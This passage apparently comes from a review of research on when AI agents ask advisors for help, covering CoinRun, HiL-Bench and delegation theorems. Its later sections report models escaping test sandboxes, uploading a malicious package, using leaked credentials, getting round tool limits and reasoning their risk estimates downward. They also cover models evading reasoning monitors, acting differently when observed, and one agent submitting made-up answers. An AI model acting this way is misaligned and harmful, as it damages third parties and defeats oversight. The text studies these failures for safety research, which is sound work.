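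The failure became rarer when the experimenters placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) likewise relies on training in levels where the two goals lead to different behavior. This works only if the designer can train in such levels and has a reliable reward there. If both goals lead to the same behavior in every level available before deployment, the agent needs information from another source.

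In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the agent an advisor, a second agent that had trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent could let the advisor choose the action on single steps. Five of the rules they tried for deciding when to ask used the first agent's action probabilities. Under one of these rules, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. To make it ask on about 20% of steps, they set the threshold at the 20th percentile of that probability across the steps in training.

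Across 1,000 test levels, all five rules did better than no help. But the agent mostly asked at the wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself, which was the real difference from training.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns what normal observations look like and scores how far a new one differs from them. They applied it to the screen image in one version and to the agent's internal representation of that image in the other. Both versions did better than the five earlier rules, but only about as well as asking at random with a fixed probability per step. Random requests have the advantage that some come early in the level, when the advisor can still steer the agent to the coin.

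### Why the warning came too late

To see how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies for when to ask for help on the test levels, which a designer could not normally do. Both did far better than every other rule. The policy given the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal state asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

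Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. Running right was enough to earn the reward in training, so tracking the coin was unnecessary. A rule that relies on this internal state cannot react to a misplaced coin. It can react when the agent is at the wall and the level does not end, but by then the agent has already made the mistake.

Czempin, Trinh and others continued this work in a 2026 paper, which Plaut, a co-author, summarizes. In their version, the first request gives the advisor control for the rest of the level. They varied each rule's settings to compare returns when the agent asks anywhere from almost never to almost always. Their chart shows average returns from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10. Even an average of 8.2 means the coin was collected in about four levels out of five, presumably because the agent often runs into it on its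 way to the wall.

The random baseline here decides at the start of each level whether to ask for help. For example, if an agent earned 8.2 alone and 9.6 with constant help, asking at random in half of the levels would earn 8.9. A better rule has to identify the levels in which the agent would otherwise fail. Ensembles (groups of networks whose disagreement is used as a sign of novelty) and Deep SVDD did not beat the random baseline. Plaut suspects that researchers usually design such detectors for more obvious changes than a small yellow object in a new place. The networks in an ensemble may also have learned the same wrong goal, in which case their outputs would agree even as the agent ran past the coin. Kosoy's agent has a similar weakness, since an error that all its live hypotheses share never causes it to delegate.

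Two simple rules did best: one asked for help when the probability of the most likely action fell below a threshold, and the other asked with the same small probability at every step. The second rule works because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing, which gives it more chances to ask. With a probability of 0.5% per step, it would ask at least once in 22% of levels that last 50 steps and in 92% of those that last 500. Asking this late helps only because reaching the wall does no harm. Plaut describes the success of all the methods as moderate at best, and suggests changing the game so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal, which would prevent it from asking for help at the wall.

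### A language model as the advisor

The advisor in CoinRun had trained on the test levels, but a designer may have only a less suitable one. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) used language models with no training for the task as advisors. The agent crosses a grid of ice, earning 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it falls into a hole. At each step, its network computes the action probabilities 100 times, with a random 20% of its units switched off each time. The agent's uncertainty is high if the results differ from one another or if each spreads its probability across several actions. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the language model receives a description of the nearby tiles and the network's suggested move, then chooses the agent's move.

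Asking an advisor for help brought no consistent gain on new maps of the same size as in training. On 8×8 maps, the agent earned a reward of 0.79 both alone and with the largest advisor, a model with 72 billion parameters. The agent consulted this advisor on 29% of steps, but the advisor changed fewer than 1% of the moves. A model with 3 billion parameters intervened more often and lowered the reward to 0.71.

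An agent trained on 8×8 maps earned nothing on 4×4 maps when it acted alone. With an advisor of 32 or 72 billion parameters, it earned 0.95 on 4×4 maps, but only 0.58 and 0.68 on 7×7 maps. With an advisor of 7 billion parameters, it never reached the goal on any of the smaller maps.

The agent consulted its advisor on every step of these transfer tests. The language model therefore made every move, and the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models rejected the network's suggestion about half the time. The reward of 0.95 is evidence that a large enough model can guide the agent across a small map, but the uncertainty measure did not help the agent choose when to ask.

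### Missing details in office work

An agent built on a language model can ask its question in words, and the answer can be a fact instead of an action. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents ask when they lack a detail they cannot work out. Annotators removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve. One task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database, with no definition of "quick".

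The agent usually discovers these gaps only as it works. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the gaps when it could read a database task but not inspect the database, and 61% when it could do both. To fill a gap, the agent can ask a simulated person a question. A separate language model compares the question with a list of the missing details and returns the right answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise, the agent learns only that its question was irrelevant.

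Trinh and colleagues score the agent's questions by precision, the share that target a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves. They combine the two as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asked 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, and resolved 80% of the gaps would have an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds.

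| Tasks | Model | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
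| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Success falls much further than recall because the agent has to resolve every gap to succeed. If an agent resolved each of four gaps independently with a probability of 61%, it would resolve all four in only 14% of runs. With three runs per task, it would succeed at least once on 36% of tasks, close to Claude's 39.3%.

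The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, although the tasks had 3.8 gaps on average. Claude asked more, but sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues found this in 45% of Claude's "alignment" failures, in which it pursued the wrong objective or made something up. That figure comes from only 20 database failures, in runs where Claude could not ask questions. When it could ask, the share was still 40%, again based on 20 failures.

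### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a successful question added 0.55 to the total reward, so asking raised the expected reward if the chance of success was above about 15%.

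In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of its kind. In their announcement, they report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points for databases and 17 for programming. The share of tasks solved also rose. Each version also improved on the other kind of task, which suggests that the models had learned something general about when to ask, although 30 tasks is a small test.

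Newer models do much better. By early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, about twice Claude Opus 4.6's 38.3. Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 77.3. The leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with those in the paper, since Opus 4.6 solved 24% of all tasks there.

The software around a model also affects how often it asks. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding tools, some of which discourage questions once the agent has begun to write code. With standard settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Custom instructions and an extra tool for asking raised these figures to 53% and 15%. Codex responded most to being told that it must ask, which raised its questions from 0.5 to 4.7 per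 run. Claude Code gained more from a rule against inferring missing details from the existing code.

In another study of long tasks with missing details, Scale Labs found that clarification recovered much but not all of the lost performance, because an early misunderstanding can cause further errors. To ask in time, an agent must recognize which tasks it would otherwise fail. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average accuracy better than before, but that they have not consistently become better at telling which tasks they will solve.

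### Quitting when nobody can help

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) let agents abandon a task instead of asking for help. They tested 12 language models on 144 tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The instructions were harmless but left out important details. In one example, the agent has to grant access to a person whose name is ambiguous. Another language model simulated the tools, and a third rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

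A sentence telling the agent that it could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling it that it must quit in certain cases, such as when it could not rule out negative consequences, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 and it quit 72% of the tasks, yet its helpfulness barely changed, from 1.05 to 1.03. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell more, from 1.16 to 0.85.

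Plaut, who worked on the study, acknowledges that it does not separate the effect of quitting from that of a prompt that stresses safety. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, never quit when given the simpler instruction, but its safety score still rose from 0.27 to 0.37. Some of the improvement in other models may therefore also come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

### What a test of the theorems would need

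The theorems predict that as an agent's horizon grows, it will ask on a shrinking share of steps and its average loss will go to zero. The CoinRun and ice-grid experiments cannot test this, because their agents do not learn from the advisor's answers. If such an agent loses 0.4 per level compared with its advisor, it will lose about 400 over 1,000 levels and 4,000 over 10,000, so its regret grows linearly. Plaut lists learning from the advisor's demonstrations in CoinRun as future work. The HiL-Bench training changes how agents ask, but Trinh and colleagues compared success before and after training, not total loss over increasingly long runs. None of these studies compares an agent's regret with a proven bound.

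Most of the mistakes are also recoverable. A character that misses the coin gets a new level, and a fall through the ice ends only one episode. In HiL-Bench, an agent that independently fails two runs out of three would still solve 70% of tasks, but in an environment with a trap, it could not recover from its first fatal failure. The simulated bank transfers and unlocked doors would be harder to undo in reality, but each simulation ends with its task, so the agent never faces the consequences.

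Except on the ice grid, the advisors are unusually reliable. CoinRun's advisor was trained on the kind of level where the agent needed help. The simulated person in HiL-Bench has a list of correct answers and errs mainly by rejecting about 9% of valid questions. A real person might give a wrong answer or reply too late.

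## Which assumptions hold for deep learning agents

The proven guarantee would apply to a deep neural network only if the network met every premise of the proof. Weaker versions of some premises would still give a useful bound. The hardest premise to establish is that a trained network follows the delegation rule at all.

### The right candidate, and the means to find it

Kosoy's agent needs a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and Plaut and colleagues' agent needs a class of policies that includes the advisor's. Each setting of a neural network's weights gives a policy, so the network's class is all the policies it can represent. A large network can represent so many policies that one of them probably comes close to the advisor's.

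However, the same size weakens the bound on mistakes in Plaut and colleagues' theorem, which grows with the VC dimension of the class. For common network designs, the VC dimension is at least roughly the number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the bound would be at least about a billion mistakes, so it would not limit mistakes in a run of a million steps. Trained networks usually generalize much better than their VC dimension suggests, but the proof cannot account for this.

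Coming close to the advisor's policy may not be enough either. Suppose the best policy in the class differs from the advisor's on 1% of steps. Even an agent that learned this policy perfectly would make about 10,000 mistakes in a million steps. With one-dimensional inputs, L = 1 and a distance threshold of 0.001, each mistake could add 0.001 to the risk. The bound on the probability of catastrophe would then be 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the bound at or below 0.1, the two policies could differ on at most one step in 10,000.

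Kosoy's agent must also compute the probability of every hypothesis, whereas the usual training method produces a single set of weights. Her safety check only has to establish whether any hypothesis with a probability above η forbids the action, and a designer might try to do this with an ensemble of networks. But even if each network were an independent draw from the correct posterior, ten of them would miss a hypothesis with a probability of 0.001 in 99% of cases. The designer would need about 4,600 networks for a 99% chance of including it. Real ensembles are less varied than independent draws, because their members can all learn the same wrong goal.

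Plaut and colleagues' 2025 proof is more promising for deep learning because its safety reduction works with any learner that picks its action before seeing the advisor's answer and makes few enough mistakes. A neural network could be used if someone proved a suitable limit on its mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove such a limit only for simpler policy classes, using a vote over a huge number of policies.

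### Partial views and high dimensions

Both models assume that the agent observes the full state, which contains everything that affects what can happen next. A camera image or a page of text rarely contains all of this information. Kosoy's theorem also requires a finite number of states, but Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in the real world never meets exactly the same state twice.

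A designer can restore full observation by treating the agent's whole history as its state. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, but using histories as states breaks their assumption of smooth inputs, because each history contains the previous one and so must fall in a tiny part of the space of possible histories. Their guarantee then covers only policy classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, which excludes even simple threshold rules. Kosoy has not published a theorem for sane advisors and partly observed states.

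Long histories and images also have many dimensions. A 64-by-64-pixel color image consists of 12,288 numbers. If each counted as a dimension, then by the formula for queries the agent would ask the advisor on 99.9% of a million steps, and the share would fall to 10% only after about 10^24,578 steps.

The agent could ask far less often if a network first compressed each image. With three numbers per image, the formula has the agent asking on 18% of a million steps, before constant factors. But local generalization would have to hold for the compressed images, so the three numbers would have to preserve every difference that affects safety. The network in the CoinRun experiment apparently kept no information about the coin. With a compression like that, the agent would ask less often because it could not detect a difference it should ask about.

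### A safe advisor who answers in time

Kosoy's advisor must choose safely even in states that only the agent would bring about, such as the half-built reactor in her critic's example. Plaut and colleagues allow the advisor to make mistakes, but their agent is then only about as safe as the advisor, who may not be competent in such states.

Both models also pause the environment until the advisor answers. Plaut warns that requests may become unmanageable if there are too many agents per supervisor. If each agent acts every 30 seconds, asks on 3% of its steps, and needs two minutes of a person's time per answer, one person could serve about eight agents. If agents asked on only 0.1% of steps, one person could serve 250, though some agents would still have to wait when several asked at once.

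An agent that waits for advice needs something safe to do in the meantime, and neither theorem covers late answers. Another AI system could reply faster as the advisor, but Plaut notes that it may fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the agent.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar state

A good policy for familiar situations does not determine what to do in a new one. In Plaut's example, a robot learns to make coffee on counters that hold only mugs and ingredients, then encounters a counter where a vase is in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data fit all three possibilities. The robot has to notice that it doesn't know which is true. Failing to recognize what is there can be deadly, as when a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk.

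Plaut and colleagues' agent recognizes such cases by computing exact distances between states, which Plaut calls unrealistic. Some errors in these distances would do little damage. If the true distance were never more than twice the measured one, the harm from each mistake would at most double, and so would the bound on added risk.

The distance check can also make a different kind of error, which is to overlook a new object altogether. In the one-dimensional example from the 2025 theorem, the learner makes about 32 mistakes in a million steps, and the check has to make each of them nearly harmless. If the check failed on 5% of these mistakes and each failure were fatal, the agent would have an 81% chance of causing a catastrophe. To keep the risk to 1%, the check could fail on only about one mistake in 3,200.

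A language model's confidence in an answer gives some indication of whether the answer is right. Plaut reports a test of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with confidence measured as the probability a model gave to its chosen answer. In models trained for chat, this probability did not match how often they were right, and more capable chat models were no better calibrated. But correct answers still tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, especially in more capable models.

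A rule for when to ask only needs the model to give its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. If a model always gave its correct answers a probability of 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.8, a threshold of 0.85 would separate them perfectly, even though neither probability is accurate. However, a multiple-choice question takes one step, while an agent's earlier steps can influence how it interprets later evidence.

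### Models that treated real systems as simulated

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

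Anthropic later showed each output from this run on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in its written reasoning on only 1% of its actions. An unreleased research model spent a period testing whether the internet was real. In its own reasoning, it counted 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that judged the same evidence piece by piece counted 66%.

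These comparisons probably overstate the gap, because the copies had to answer a question that the original models could ignore. Mythos 5 ignored the question on 27% of its actions. But on 72% it described the evidence as part of a simulation, so it could recognize the signs and still misinterpret them in context.

Better recognition also did not reliably change what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic reran it from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package, with stronger evidence that the network was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route in every rerun, but in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

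In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company. It went ahead with the attack because it assumed the company was part of the exercise, since the company was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. An alarm for real systems would not have helped, because the model's error was about whether it had permission to attack.

These cases do not show that the models would have refused to ask for help, because none of them had an advisor. A clear way to stop can matter a great deal. Anthropic reran the research model with a command that let it end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. It quit every time within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone down, but only 40% of the time within ten turns of its later deliberation about whether the internet was real. Without the command, it stopped its attack in only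 5.5% of reruns from the point where it had originally stopped.

The incidents also don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Anthropic found three of them in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. All four occurred in tests that the same outside partner ran without the released models' safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a separate test in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, but this rate is for one model in one unusual setting. The transcripts also can't establish what a model believed. Some analyses of Mythos 5's internal activity suggested doubts that it had not written down,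 but Anthropic considers those analyses inconclusive.

### A written rule and a trained policy

Kosoy's agent delegates whenever a hypothesis it hasn't ruled out implies that the advisor would never take the action being considered. This rule is part of the program, so the agent follows it at every step. Training a network to ask for help produces a policy that asked at the right times during training, but many different rules could lead to that behavior. For example, the network might ask whenever it is uncertain, or only when an input resembles those on which asking was rewarded. These two rules lead to different behavior in unfamiliar situations, where the guarantee matters most.

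A designer could instead put the rule in ordinary software around the network. The software would hand control to the advisor whenever the check failed. It would follow the rule exactly, but it would rely on the network's estimates of distance or uncertainty, and it would have to cover every route by which the agent could act.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows why the last condition is difficult to meet. In some cases, Claude used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. In others, it worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The restriction itself was a reason to stop or ask, so no novelty detector was necessary. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 also told a local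 police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. These cases show that a model may treat a limit as an obstacle, but not how often it would do so if it could ask for permission.

Instructions are another way to give a model a rule, but their effect can fade quickly. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 with a reminder to interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of cases when the reminder came immediately before its next action. It stopped in 55% with one turn in between and in 40% with three. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model's continued activity overrides the instruction.

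A model may also adjust its beliefs to fit what it is already doing. At one point, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. Kosoy's rule with η = 0.01 would keep a hypothesis with that probability, so the hypothesis could block the action. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding despite this risk, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. In similar exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. No threshold gives much protection if an agent can reason its way to an estimate below it. In Kosoy's proof, probabilities change only when the agent observes something or discards hypotheses that have become unlikely.

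The trained policy would not have to match the rule perfectly. If it departs from the rule with a probability of at most δ per step, the chance of any departure over T steps is at most δT, so departures add at most δT to the risk of catastrophe. To keep this bound to 1% over a million steps, δ must be at most one in 100 million. A tester would need about 300 million steps without a departure to be 95% confident that the probability is that low.

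The tests would also have to represent the situations the agent will face later, and a model may behave differently when it appears to be observed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions and in 27% when the question was described as a private note. Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated copy of the incident. These models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these tests imply for real systems.

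### Would a misaligned agent ask?

An agent with the wrong goal might avoid asking for help because the answer could interfere with that goal. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty. But he intends asking for help to be part of training, which may continue after deployment, rather than a way to catch misaligned systems once they are deployed. The aim is to build an agent that is uncertain about its true objective and so has a reason to ask.

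Suppose the coffee robot saves time worth 1 by knocking the vase aside if nobody minds, but causes a loss of 20 if somebody does, and that asking first reduces the payoff by 0.1. A robot that is 90% sure nobody minds expects to lose 1.1 by going ahead and to gain 0.8 by asking first and acting only with permission. But a robot that is 99.9% sure expects to gain 0.98 by going ahead and 0.90 by asking, so it doesn't ask. The incentive to ask therefore disappears if training leaves the agent confident in a wrong goal.

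Plaut's reply therefore depends on a training method that produces the right uncertainty and preserves it. The theorem he offers as an example does not supply such a method, because its agent asks whenever its program requires it to, regardless of what it might gain. An agent could also learn to ask only when it is supervised. Plaut describes the move from supervised to unsupervised work as a critical change of situation in which an apparently aligned agent may start to misbehave.

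Anthropic found that the models in the 2026 incidents recklessly pursued their assigned tasks. It found no other goals and no attempts to conceal anything, so the incidents are not evidence of this kind of strategy. Even so, when a model does not ask, whoever monitors it has to deal with the problem. Anthropic's experimental monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior in Anthropic's tests.

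### Remedies under study

Plaut and colleagues have no theorem yet for an agent that starts with a set of recorded examples. In their one-dimensional example, the distance check causes only about 1,000 of the roughly 32,000 queries, before constant factors. The rest are random queries that train the learner, so recorded examples would have to replace many of those to reduce the total much. But the proof requires the random queries to be a fair sample of the situations the agent currently faces, and old records may not be. Plaut cites networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on those from other hospitals.

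No theorem yet covers an agent with an imperfect novelty detector, and Plaut lists this as future work. A useful theorem would have to allow for both small errors in distance and new objects that the detector misses entirely. Existing theorems only partly cover efficient approximations, because each faster learner would need its own proof that it makes few mistakes. Liaw and Plaut's theorem covers agents that have no advisor but can safely abstain.

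Experiments support better training, but it comes with no guarantee. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.
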